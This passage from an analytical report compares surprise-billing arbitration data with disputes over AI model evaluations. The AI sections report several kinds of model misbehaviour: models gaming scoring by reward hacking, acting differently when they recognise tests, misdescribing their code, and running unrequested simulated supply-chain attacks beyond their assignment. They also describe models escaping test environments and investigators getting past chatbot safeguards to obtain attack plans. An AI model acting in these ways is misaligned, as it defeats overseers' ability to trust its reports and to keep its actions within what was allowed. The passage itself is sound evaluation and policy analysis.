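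The 48 cases were not a random sample either. In another paper, the Administrative Appeals Tribunal said that traditional testimony is sometimes best and that a single expert can be appropriate. Its members may therefore have used concurrent evidence mainly where they expected it to work. When experts agree after a private meeting, the judge can't easily tell whether the evidence persuaded one of them or the other was more forceful. In a better test, pairs of experts would estimate quantities that the researchers already know, with half of the pairs testifying together and half separately.

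### Final offers and surprise medical bills

By far the largest body of data on final-offer rules comes from American health care. Under the No Surprises Act, patients who get emergency treatment from a doctor outside their insurer's network generally pay only what they would have paid inside it. The insurer and the provider (a doctor, hospital or air ambulance company) must agree on the rest. The National Law Review's *No Surprises Act Enters a New Phase* (2026) sets out the steps:

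1. The insurer makes a first payment or refuses to pay.
2. The two sides have 30 business days to negotiate.
3. If they fail, either can start arbitration, and each submits an offer.
4. The arbitrator picks one of the two offers.

The arbitrator must consider the **qualifying payment amount**, among other factors. This is roughly the median rate that the insurer has negotiated with similar providers in the same region for the same service. Insurers often use it as their offer.

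The federal government opened the system in April 2022. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that publishes the results, gives these figures for 2025 in its *Supplemental Background on Federal Independent Dispute Resolution Public Use Files*:

| | January to June | July to December |
|---|---|---|
| Disputes filed | 1,186,812 | 1,372,563 |
| Payment decisions | 1,082,247 | 1,145,039 |
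| Provider won | 88% | 85% |
| Provider won, without defaults | 87% | 84% |

In a default, one side fails to make an offer or pay its fees, so the other side wins automatically.

Parties filed about 2.56 million disputes in 2025. *No Surprises dispute volume grows 77% in one year* (Becker's, 2026) puts the government's forecast at about 22,000 a year, while *The No Surprises Act IDR Process* (Georgetown CHIR) puts it at 17,000. Parties filed another 1.75 million in the first half of 2026, about 47% more than in the same months of 2025, according to Becker's. As of November 2026, CMS's page *Independent dispute resolution reports* had outcomes only through the end of 2025.

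In that half-year, the winning offer was above the insurer's benchmark in about 87% of decisions. Mondaq's *No Surprises Here* (2026) puts the median award for 2025 at nearly four times the benchmark. In disputes that providers won, the median award was 4.45 times the benchmark and a tenth of awards were at least 17.7 times the benchmark, according to Becker's summary of a study by Hoadley and Watts, *Spending On IDR Process Pushes No Surprises Act Costs*.

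The providers' win rate depends on what each side offers and which disputes the providers bring, as well as on the arbitrator, so it isn't enough to show that arbitrators favor providers. Suppose the benchmark for a treatment is $100. Arbitration takes time and money, so providers bring only the cases in which they think $100 is much too low. Suppose also that in those cases, a fair-minded arbitrator's own figure follows a bell curve with a mean of $200 and a standard deviation of $40. She picks whichever offer is closer to her figure.

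| Insurer's offer | Provider's offer | Chance that the provider wins |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | $220 | 84% |
| $100 | $300 | 50% |
| $150 | $250 | 50% |
| $160 | $220 | 60% |

The arbitrator is the same in every row. In the first row, the provider wins 84% of the time because the insurer insists on its benchmark, while the provider asks for only a little more than the arbitrator thinks is fair. An even record wouldn't show that the arbitrator was fair, either. If she were known to favor providers, both sides could raise their offers until each again won half the time.

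In the final-offer equilibrium, both sides adjust their offers to what the arbitrator is likely to think, so each wins half its cases whichever disputes the providers bring. A win rate of 85% therefore suggests that at least one side isn't adjusting its offers this way. This fits with CMS's report that insurers often base their offers on the benchmark, while providers often use past payments. Insurers may have a reason to keep losing, because an insurer that offers more than its benchmark in one dispute gives providers a higher number to cite in the next, and perhaps in negotiations over its ordinary rates.

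The differences between arbitrators are better evidence that something is wrong. Becker's reports that one arbitration company ruled for providers in 99.4% of disputes, with a median award of about six times the benchmark, while another ruled for them in 54.5%, with a median of about 1.6 times. A difference this large could hardly be due to chance if the government had assigned the disputes at random. Without random assignment, some of it could come from the kinds of treatment each company handled. But the companies with the highest provider win rates also handled the most cases, which Hoadley and Watts think is consistent with providers steering disputes toward favorable arbitrators. Arbitrators collect a fee for each dispute, and providers and hospitals file nearly all of them. If providers can influence who gets the work, arbitrators have an incentive to favor them, much as the Gujarat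 auditors had an incentive to favor the plants that chose them.

The rule has also failed to keep winning offers near the benchmark. Rosso and Shen (2025), in *No Surprises Act Independent Dispute Resolution Process and Data Analysis for 2024*, found that the median winning offer for surgery rose from about three times the benchmark in early 2023 to about 13 times in late 2024. The risk of losing restrains a provider only if arbitrators reject extreme offers or insurers make better offers. Each win may also support a higher offer next time, if providers base new offers on past payments that include earlier awards. Healthcare Dive quotes Hoadley and Watts as saying that providers have a clear incentive "to ask for higher and higher amounts".

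Providers object that the benchmark is too low. The American College of Emergency Physicians' *Flawed Health Affairs Analysis of Surprise Billing Process* (2026) makes this objection to Hoadley and Watts's study. Insurers calculate the benchmark, and in August 2026 a federal appeals court rejected two parts of the official method. According to Mondaq's *No Surprises Act* (2026), insurers had left out bonuses and had been allowed to count "ghost rates", which appear in contracts with providers who don't perform the service and so never bargained over its price.

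The Congressional Research Service (2026) avoided much of this problem by comparing awards for emergency care in 14 states with the in-network rates of providers who used the arbitration system. In more than 95% of disputes from the first half of 2024, the winning offer was above the median in-network rate for 2025. So a faulty benchmark probably isn't the main reason awards look high, at least for emergency care. But this doesn't prove that awards are too high, because doctors may accept lower rates inside a network in return for the patients the insurer sends them, and nobody can observe what a fair price would be without that benefit.

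The Employee Benefit Research Institute estimates that No Surprises Act disputes closed in 2025 added $8.39 billion to what health plans owed, or about 63 cents for every $100 of employers' health plan costs (Atta 2026, *No Surprises Act Arbitration Added $8.39B in 2025 Plan Obligations*). Providers may not collect all of it. In September 2026 a federal appeals court held that a surgery practice with more than $3 million in unpaid awards could not sue the insurer Cigna to enforce them, and could only complain to regulators.

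## Where developers' and governments' measurements of AI models have differed

An arbitrator in a medical billing dispute knows that both offers are for the same treatment, but two evaluations that name the same AI model may measure different things. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic test their own models, and public bodies in the United States and Britain also test some of them. When the results differ, the cause may be how each side ran its tests rather than a disagreement about the model.

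In an **AI capability evaluation**, evaluators give a model a set of tasks and measure how well it does them, for example the percentage of programming problems it solves. They use similar methods to measure behavior, such as how often a model refuses dangerous requests. In a **developer-commissioned evaluation**, the developer or an outside body it chose does the testing. In a **regulator-commissioned evaluation**, a public body or a tester it chose does the testing. The term applies even if the public body has no regulatory power. Some laws and company policies set a **capability threshold**, a level of measured ability at which the developer must add safeguards or restrict access.

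### How the test set-up changes the score

The **test set-up** consists of the model version, the tools the model can use, the software around it, the computing budget, the safeguards and the scoring rule. Changing any of these can change the score even if the tasks stay the same.

An early example comes from FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved more than 25% of them. Epoch AI, the research group behind the test, got about 10% when it tested the version of o3 released in April 2025. OpenAI may have given the model more computing time or better software, and the two organizations used different selections of problems. Both figures could therefore be correct, but customers could only buy the version that Epoch tested.

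The software used to run a model can alone make a large difference to its score. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzles that people can solve but AI models at first could not. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, gave two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same day. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software, which treats every developer's models alike, and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in its working memory. The midpoint, 81.3%, does not describe the model's performance with either. The first score is better for comparing models from different companies, and the second is better for predicting what customers could achieve with OpenAI's features.

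Estimates by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, varied even more. METR estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. Its figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were 11.3, 71 and more than 270 hours, depending on the set-up, and METR did not consider them robust. The highest is about 24 times the lowest, whereas the opposing experts in the Dell case differed by a factor of 2.3. METR had warned in May 2026 that, with its tasks, measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and only the lowest figure is below that limit.

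The computing budget matters partly because it limits how many attempts a model gets. A model that solves a task in 20% of attempts has an 89% chance of solving it at least once in ten independent attempts, so one evaluator could report 20% and another 89% without either making a mistake. The 89% figure is more relevant to a programmer who can check each program and discard the bad ones, while the 20% figure is more relevant if a failed attempt would do damage or give an attacker away.

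Models sometimes pass a test by exploiting a flaw in it instead of doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. A model's score then depends on how the evaluator counts these passes. Suppose a model does 50 of 100 tasks properly, fails 30 and exploits flaws in the other 20. Its score is 50% if the evaluator counts those 20 as failures, 70% if the evaluator counts them as successes, and 62.5% if the evaluator leaves them out.

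Even evaluators who set out to measure these shortcuts get different answers. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports that the startup Gray Swan found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 exploited the scoring 4.1% of the time in a test with 25 scenarios. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, on the forum LessWrong, peralice (2026) reported a rate of about 30% for the same model on another set of tests. The second set consists largely of "honeypots", tasks that offer the model a tempting shortcut, so a higher rate is unsurprising. Neither tester was a developer or a government, and the gap can be explained without a client's influence, as with the 29 teams that analyzed the same soccer data.

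### The GAO's covert tests of four chatbots

The main recent dispute between a public body and developers began when the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, released its report *Artificial Intelligence* on November 18, 2026. Senator Maggie Hassan had asked the agency how people could misuse commercial AI. In spring 2026, GAO investigators tried to get ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to help plan an attack.

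MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* reports that GAO used survey and web-traffic data to choose four widely used chatbots. It randomly assigned two to a scenario about a bomb meant to kill many people and two to a scenario about an attack on the electrical grid. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* reports that the developers didn't know about the tests.

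The requests triggered safeguards on all four platforms, but the investigators got past them and obtained usable information from each chatbot in less than 12 hours. They checked the information through research, site visits and interviews with experts, and concluded that the plans were largely viable. GAO withheld the requests and did not say which chatbot gave which answers. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* mentions flaws in the plans: inaccurate maps, overlooked physical barriers and a proposed date that didn't match any scheduled event. GAO judged only whether the information could help someone plan an attack, not whether the attack would succeed, and it did not test every instruction.

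All four developers sent comments, which GAO printed in the report. Anthropic's main objection was that GAO had no baseline. Measuring **uplift**, researchers' term for how much a chatbot helps an attacker, requires knowing what the same person could have done with an ordinary search engine. GAO accepted that a controlled comparison would be useful but said measuring any gain in speed was outside the scope of its investigation.

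This reply is hard to reconcile with GAO's own summary, which says that the information wasn't new but that the chatbots turned it into viable plans "within hours, rather than weeks or months." GAO measured how long planning took with chatbots, but it had no comparison group to show how long it would have taken without them. A proper test would randomly give some investigators a chatbot and others only a search engine, and ask experts to judge the plans without knowing which group produced them.

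Anthropic also said that GAO had run too few trials for statistical significance and that nobody should use the results to compare the chatbots. GAO agreed with both points. With only two chatbots in each scenario, a difference between the groups could come from the chatbots, the scenarios or luck, even with random assignment. According to El Siglo de Durango's *¿Qué está pasando?*, Anthropic added that it could not verify the results itself.

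OpenAI objected that the report didn't consistently separate what ChatGPT had contributed from what came from the investigators, outside research or GAO's own analysis. This objection has some force, because the investigators used outside sources and their own experience to assemble the plans. A plan that an experienced investigator makes with a chatbot's help doesn't show what a beginner could do. GAO replied that ChatGPT had in the end provided information that could be used in an attack, and referred OpenAI to further details in the description of GAO's methods.

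The other complaints concerned whether the tests reflected what users now encounter. Google said GAO had tested earlier models. SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, said GAO had used paid American accounts, which it considers less risky than free or foreign ones. A user with a different kind of account might therefore have faced stricter safeguards. All four companies said their products had improved since the spring.

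### One set of answers, two ways to count them

Much of this dispute comes from counting the same answers in different ways. FedScoop reports that a company it doesn't name discussed more than 300 of GAO's requests with the agency. The company said about a third had led to harmless answers, a third to refusals and a third to something less harmful than the investigators had asked for. It was describing the typical response, but Kevin Walsh of GAO was referring to the worst ones when he replied, "We got the nefarious information that we were after".

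OpenAI's review makes it possible to put rough numbers on this. The company looked at 325 of ChatGPT's responses and said that three had fallen short of its policies. If all three were among the 325, more than 99% of the responses were acceptable by OpenAI's standard. But a user who keeps asking needs only one bad response. If each request independently had a 3 in 325 chance of getting one, the chances would add up as follows:

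| Requests | Chance of at least one such response |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9% |
| 10 | 9% |
| 100 | 60% |
| 325 | 95% |

A determined user can learn from each refusal, so real requests aren't independent, and persistence may succeed sooner than the table suggests. The three responses also may not be the ones GAO considered useful to an attacker, because OpenAI was applying its own policies. Still, a developer can truthfully report a failure rate below 1% for a chatbot while a public body truthfully reports that the same chatbot failed.

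An earlier test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate measured how often chatbots helped would-be attackers, rather than whether they ever did. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that eight of the ten chatbots helped in more than half of their responses. Perplexity helped in 100% of its responses and Meta AI in 97%, while Claude discouraged the user in 76%. Claude was among the safest chatbots in that test, but GAO later obtained usable information from all four chatbots it tried, including Claude. The tests used different requests and perhaps different model versions, but the results could have differed in this way even if both had been the same, because a chatbot that usually refuses can still help occasionally.

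One clear failure is enough to show that safeguards can fail, so GAO's small number of trials hardly weakens that claim. But the trials are much too few to show how often safeguards fail or which chatbot is safest, and without a baseline they can't show how much a chatbot adds to the danger.

OpenAI then replayed the requests behind the 325 responses on its newer GPT-6 Astra, much as an expert might rerun a model with a corrected input. Astra generally refused more often or offered safer alternatives, and it refused the requests that had led to the three bad responses. Nobody outside OpenAI checked this result, and even if it is accurate, the replay was a narrower test than GAO's. GAO's investigators were trying to get information from the models and could change their approach when one refused. A replay shows only that requests written for an older model no longer work. To show that Astra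 is safer against a persistent user, someone would have to give new investigators 12 hours to try to get information from it.

GAO designed the tests, judged the results and replied to the objections, and no neutral fact-finder ruled on the disagreement. GAO made no recommendations. Its findings are about models from the spring, while OpenAI's are about a later model.

### Tests without safeguards, and a case of agreement

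GAO tested the chatbots as customers use them. Other public testers examine what a model can do when its developer removes some of the protections. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested GPT-6 Astra before its release with OpenAI's filters for hacking requests switched off. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026), the model carried out a supply-chain attack that nobody had requested, on targets outside its assignment, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Supply-chain attacks reach a victim through software that the victim relies on. All the attacks in these tests took place in simulation.

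OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) says that the public version refuses advanced hacking requests. The institute's finding is consistent with this, because the institute tested the model without the filters that customers face. Its percentage therefore doesn't estimate how often a customer would see such an attack. OpenAI's statement covers only the public version with its filters working, so it doesn't estimate what the model would do if they failed. Neither shows whether the filters would have stopped these particular attacks. Nobody had asked for the attacks, so a filter applied only to users' requests might have had nothing to block. Both sides regarded the model's hacking ability as serious, since OpenAI had put Astra in Critical, its highest risk category for cyberattacks.

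Outside tests can also confirm a developer's own results. In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's side. Anthropic used tests it had developed for its own models, with some safeguards outside the models disabled. The tests covered, among other things, flattery of the user, attempts at self-preservation, help with misuse and the ability to undermine safety tests.

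OpenAI wrote that its reasoning models, such as o3, had held up well across difficult scenarios, and that it had found similar results internally. The competitor that tested the models had no obvious reason to make them look good, which makes the agreement more convincing. But OpenAI was describing a broad pattern, that its reasoning models tended to do best, rather than matching percentages. Two testers can agree on such a ranking and still differ widely on how often a model misbehaves. They might also miss the same problems if they build similar tests.

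### What a failed test can show

A model that succeeds at a task can evidently do it, at least with that set-up. If it fails, either it can't do the task or the evaluator didn't get its best performance. **Elicitation** means getting a model to perform as well as it can on a test, which may require writing clearer instructions, supplying better tools, allowing more time or switching off refusals that hide what the model can do.

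More trials solve only part of this problem. If a model fails a task in all 20 attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 14% at the usual 95% confidence level, because a model with that rate would fail 20 times in a row about 5% of the time. After 300 failures in a row, the limit falls to about 1%. But both limits apply only to the set-up the evaluator used, and extending them to other set-ups could be misleading. On ARC-AGI-3, an evaluator who tried only the standard software might have thought that more than a third of the test was beyond GPT-6 Astra.

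This makes conflicting capability estimates different from BP's and the government's estimates of spilled oil, where neither the higher nor the lower figure is automatically more believable if the experts are equally careful. When two equally careful evaluators test whether a model can do something, the higher score is usually more informative, because the lower one may reflect weak elicitation. The exception is when the higher score is inflated, for example because the model had seen the answers during training, exploited the scoring or had too much help from the tester. OpenAI's complaint about where the content of GAO's attack plans came from is an objection that the tester helped too much.

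Developers' incentives depend on what a test measures. A high score in mathematics helps sell a model, so the developer has a strong reason to look for the set-up that produces the best performance. If the test measures dangerous abilities, a high score may put the model over a capability threshold and delay its release, which gives the developer less reason to try other set-ups after the model fails. These incentives can skew results without the developer saying anything false, just as an expert can stay honest while choosing every input in the client's favor. A public body that wants to demonstrate a danger may search harder for a set-up that reveals it, but may also know less about how to get good results from a particular model.

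### When models recognize tests

Better elicitation doesn't help if a model behaves differently because it recognizes the test. A low rate of misbehavior in the test might then be weak evidence of how the model behaves in ordinary use. OpenAI has written that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of behavioral evaluations. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reported that Neo Research had found that the Chinese models Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro could also tell when someone was evaluating them.

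OpenAI returned to the subject in *How we measure alignment* (December 3, 2026), which describes its use of fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial audits. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) summarizes OpenAI's warning that each generation of models is better at recognizing fixed tests, because stronger models more easily notice invented data, inconsistent answers from simulated tools and obstacles that seem designed to provoke a certain response. Simulated tools can reveal even a simulation that starts from real conversations. OpenAI said that it might therefore overestimate or underestimate how often a model will misbehave in real use.

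In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) of OpenAI compared six models' behavior in a safety test with their behavior in similar situations from real use. The test measured whether a model heeds warnings that it comes across during a long task. They found that the test overestimated how badly the models behave in real use, which is the opposite of the obvious worry that a model will behave well only when it thinks someone is testing it. According to Infobae, the real cases came from anonymized records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool.

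All six models did worse in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. In 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, depending on the model, the model's reasoning included a statement that it was being evaluated. The same statement appeared, wrongly, in 4.6% to 23.5% of cases in real use.

Noticing the test mattered less than what the model thought the test was for:

| What the model thought the test measured | Success rate |
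|---|---|
| Whether it heeds warnings (correct) | 61.3% |
| Whether it resists malicious instructions (incorrect) | 22.8% |
| All attempts | 46.1% |

The second group had apparently misidentified the warning as a prompt injection, a malicious instruction that an attacker hides in material the model reads. Models should ignore prompt injections, so a model could fail this test by doing what a test of resistance to prompt injection would reward.

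These success rates alone can't prove that the mistaken guess caused the failures, because difficult cases might have caused both the guess and the failures. Hsu and Arnesen therefore changed what they told the models. Telling them only that the task was an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling them the correct purpose or an incorrect one changed the success rate substantially, in opposite directions.

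This is good evidence that a model's guess about whether it is being tested can change the result. The size of the gap between tests and real use is less certain, because the test cases only roughly matched real ones and the study covered six models. A model's written reasoning is also an imperfect record, since the model might recognize a test without mentioning it.

peralice found a different pattern in a quick experiment on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The model took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs of one honeypot task. When the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring "agent behaviour", it did so in only 7%. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the same line made little difference, with 57% of runs taking the shortcut without it and 53% with it.

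This seems to conflict with the finding that simply mentioning an evaluation has no significant effect. But the line in the Fable experiment also gave a hint of what the test measured, and that kind of information did change behavior in the OpenAI study. The models also came from different companies. The author calls the work very tentative and tried the added line on only one task, so the result shouldn't count for much until someone repeats it with more tasks.

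The same experiment shows why a low score can need a closer look. Fable 5.2 took almost no shortcuts in most of the author's other honeypots, and the few cases that the automatic grader had marked as cheating looked at first like grader errors. On closer reading, the author found that the model had described its solutions with slightly different numbers from those in its code, and that the differences mattered to what the solutions did. The model also exploited a flaw in a task that wasn't a honeypot, so its near-zero rate on obvious temptations didn't mean that it was honest elsewhere.

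Hsu and Arnesen's models looked less safe in the test, so an evaluator cannot assume that test recognition always makes models look safer and treat each reassuring result as a lower limit on misbehavior. Covert testing through ordinary accounts, as GAO did, removes some of the clues that give a test away, though a long series of requests about an attack may still look like a test. To learn whether its results match real use, a public body would need a comparison like the one with the Codex records, which the developer holds.

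## Who could rule on disputed AI evaluations, and which methods carry over

GAO tested chatbots through ordinary accounts, which required no permission. But a public body needs the developer's help to test a model without its safeguards or to compare test results with records of real use. Earlier in 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, could only ask for that help. According to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*, OpenAI offered the Commission access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model, while four or five meetings with Anthropic had produced no agreement on access to its Mythos model.

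On August 2, 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. It can now demand access and fine a developer that refuses, which makes it the closest thing to a referee for AI evaluations, although it is not neutral.

### The European Commission as tester and judge

The European Commission's *Article 92* lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate a model to check whether the developer is obeying the law, if the developer's documents don't settle the matter, or to investigate risks that could affect the EU as a whole. The Commission may appoint independent experts to run the tests. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reports that a scientific panel of 60 experts supports the AI Office, and the Commission can appoint panel members directly.

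The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed procedure. The Commission may demand the source code, the model's weights (the numbers, learned in training, that determine how it behaves) and any access the developer's own employees have. It may also make the developer switch off logging so that it can't watch the tests. A developer may object that an expert lacks the required independence.

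If the Commission thinks a developer has broken the law, it sends the developer its preliminary findings, and the developer has at least 21 days to reply in writing and submit its own evidence. The developer's outside lawyers and technical experts may read confidential documents in the Commission's file that the developer itself may not see. The Commission then decides. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, it can fine the developer up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

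The Commission chooses the experts, weighs their results against the developer's and sets the penalty. A neutral fact-finder gets involved only if the developer goes to court. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase a fine, which is more freedom than American appeal courts usually allow themselves. But Article 101 covers only fines. To overturn an order keeping its model off the market, a developer must rely on the EU courts' general power to annul unlawful decisions. On technical questions, those courts usually look for clear errors instead of deciding afresh.

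A court ruling may also come too late to matter. In urgent cases, if a developer appears to have broken the law, the Commission can keep its model off the market before opening formal proceedings. The developer would probably have replaced the model by the time a court reviewed that decision.

The Commission has so far used only its milder powers. In late August 2026 it sent its first formal requests for information, some covering independent external evaluations, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. In November it sent more questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about models that had escaped their test environments. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Commissioner Henna Virkkunen admitted learning of some of these incidents from the press. The Commission is also building secure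 facilities to test models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*, citing Bloomberg, reports that the European Commission may open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic in December 2026 or January 2027. The proceedings would concern the escapes, so they may not require anyone to choose between conflicting evaluations.

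### American auditors and evaluators

American lawmakers have mostly tried to create a market of private evaluators. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, describe the main laws and bills as they stood in October 2026:

| Law or bill | Status | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Enacted September 2026 | Lets evaluators apply for official status, but requires no developer to hire one |
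| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted July 2026 | Requires large frontier developers to undergo a yearly independent audit from 2028 |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Enacted May 2026 | Sets up a pilot with up to five approved evaluators |
| FRONTIER AI Act (federal) | Introduced July 2026 | Would require an assessment every six months by federally licensed evaluators |

Illinois is the only one of the three states to make the evaluation compulsory, but it lets the developer choose the auditor. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) quotes the law as requiring developers to "annually retain a third party" to audit their compliance. The auditor must be financially independent of frontier companies, which is difficult for a firm that hopes a developer will hire it again next year. A compliance audit may also leave the model's abilities unmeasured, because an auditor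 could confirm that a company followed its published safety policy without rerunning any of the company's tests.

In Connecticut, a company that passes an evaluation can use the result to support its case in civil lawsuits. A Connecticut judge might therefore be among the first neutral fact-finders to weigh such an evaluation against an opposing expert's opinion.

In September 2026 President Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord that covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026). The administration has not said how it will monitor the companies, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

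The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have separately promised to host **embedded evaluators**, outsiders who work inside the company with much the same access as its employees. Charnock and colleagues describe two early attempts. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several previously unknown ones. That summer, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had hacked another company, Hugging Face. The investigators could not query the model involved, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

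Embedded evaluators can see far more than GAO's investigators could, but only while the company lets them in. Charnock and colleagues propose that the two sides agree on terms in advance. The developer could remove narrowly defined sensitive information from a report, but the evaluator would keep editorial control and tell readers whether the removed information affected the conclusions. Serious unresolved concerns would go to the company's board and eventually to a government body.

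The federal government's testing center, now called CAISSI, could act as a check on all this, but it has no permanent leader and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It has also stopped publishing its research. Two unnamed former officials told the Associated Press that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials could soften or hide the center's findings to please the industry, while others think closer ties to the president could bring it more money and influence. If the critics are right, the center and a developer might agree about a model for reasons unrelated to its abilities.

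### What developers do with outside findings

Even a sound evaluation achieves little if the developer ignores it. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026) examined 449 evaluation reports by governments, academics and evaluation organizations, going back to March 2023. The researchers identified 179 findings that met their criteria for a significant risk. For 154 of these (86%), they found no public record of a specific and proportionate response by the developer, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model.

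Companies may have acted on some of the 86% of warnings counted as unanswered, because the researchers counted a response only if the company had publicly linked it to the finding. The general statements that all four developers made to GAO, that their products had improved since the spring, would probably not count. A company may also fix a problem without announcing it, especially a security flaw, and outsiders can't tell whether it did.

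Governments rarely compelled companies to act either. The researchers looked for policy effects in a slightly larger group of 211 findings and documented them for 40, but only one led to binding action. The effect of a finding about an AI model has mostly depended on the company's willingness to act, whereas a court's finding about barrels of oil leads to a penalty whether or not the company accepts it.

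### Who picks and pays the evaluator

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) would for now allow developers to pay their auditors, subject to strict rules. But they write that letting companies choose their own auditors has caused recurring problems in other industries, and they want to see progress toward an alternative by the end of 2026. They found little evidence on which alternative works best and recommend none.

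Under the proposed rules, an auditor's pay could not depend on the audit's result, and lead auditors could not own shares in the company they audit. Standard contract terms would make it harder for companies to shop for a lenient auditor. An oversight body would inspect auditors' work, for example by having a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access. A company could correct errors and respond to a draft, and any remaining disagreements could go to arbitration.

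Brundage and colleagues would also forbid an audit firm to depend heavily on any one client. Other industries often set the limit at 10% or 15% of a firm's yearly fees. A firm whose clients all pay the same amount needs at least seven to stay below 15%, and there are few frontier developers. They suggest that AI may need a higher limit, or that auditors could take on other kinds of clients.

Kalkar and colleagues would end the financial relationship between developer and evaluator:

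1. Companies pay compulsory fees into a pooled fund, run by an administrator whom neither companies nor evaluators control.
2. Approved evaluators submit a plan and a price for each job, and a committee picks one of the qualified bidders by rotation or competition. The company may object to a conflict of interest or a lack of expertise but can't choose.
3. The fund pays the evaluator for completing agreed stages of the work, whatever the result. An evaluator doesn't earn more by finding more failures.
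4. If the company disputes a finding, the administrator appoints other evaluators to a review panel. A protected reserve pays for the review, and neither the companies nor the original evaluator can block it.

Their main example of what goes wrong otherwise is the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another. The Gujarat experiment is better evidence for this kind of design. Random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements sharply reduced false pollution reports there. Kalkar and colleagues include versions of all three, although a competition gives the committee more room for favoritism than a lottery would.

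The review panel would serve as a neutral expert, without the power to make binding rulings. Kalkar and colleagues regard evaluation findings as "evidence, not verdicts", and leave regulators, courts, insurers and buyers to decide what follows from them. Disputes over what an evaluator may see would go to a separate arbitration authority, whose decisions would be final and binding. Under the design, no one could make a binding decision about what a model can do unless a law gave that power to a regulator or a court.

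The pooled fund seems the better design for disputed safety tests, because the rules that Brundage and colleagues propose would restrain an auditor's wish to please the client but leave the reason for it in place. Both papers have many authors who work for organizations that evaluate AI or promote evaluation, and who may therefore be inclined to overrate its benefits. There are also serious practical objections.

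Most of the bodies in Kalkar and colleagues' plan don't exist yet or have no authority to do the job. Cost is another obstacle. Brundage and colleagues warn that even a basic audit could deter a small startup from launching a product. Fees that rise with a company's size would help, but the fund would still need enough money to test models quickly, because the leading developers release new ones about every two months.

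Independent experts may be harder to find. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on independent safety evaluations of frontier AI. Many of them share professional and social circles with developers' employees. When the Commission judges an expert's independence, it must consider any contracts with AI developers in at least the previous 12 months. This rule is sensible, but it counts against many of the people with the most experience testing these models.

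Secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to check a ruling. Under Kalkar and colleagues' plan, the company and the oversight body would get the full report, while the public would get a statement of what the evaluator tested, the overall result and its limitations. Some details should stay secret, since a full account of how to get attack plans from a chatbot would help attackers. But readers would have to trust the referee on those details, as they do with the confidential parts of the Optis ruling.

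Finally, whoever appoints the referee may want a particular answer. Kalkar and colleagues suggest the body that approves evaluators could sit outside government, and Brundage and colleagues would let several governments appoint members of the oversight board. Neither arrangement would fully solve the problem in Europe. Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, so his administration might dismiss a Commission ruling against OpenAI or Anthropic even if the tests were careful.

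### Why a threshold needs a different rule

A method that works for an oil spill can fail for a capability threshold, whoever the referee is. The maximum penalty for a spill rises with each barrel, so a small error in the volume changes that maximum only slightly. Near a capability threshold, an error of one percentage point may decide whether a company can release its model, while even a 20-point error may change nothing if the result stays on the same side.

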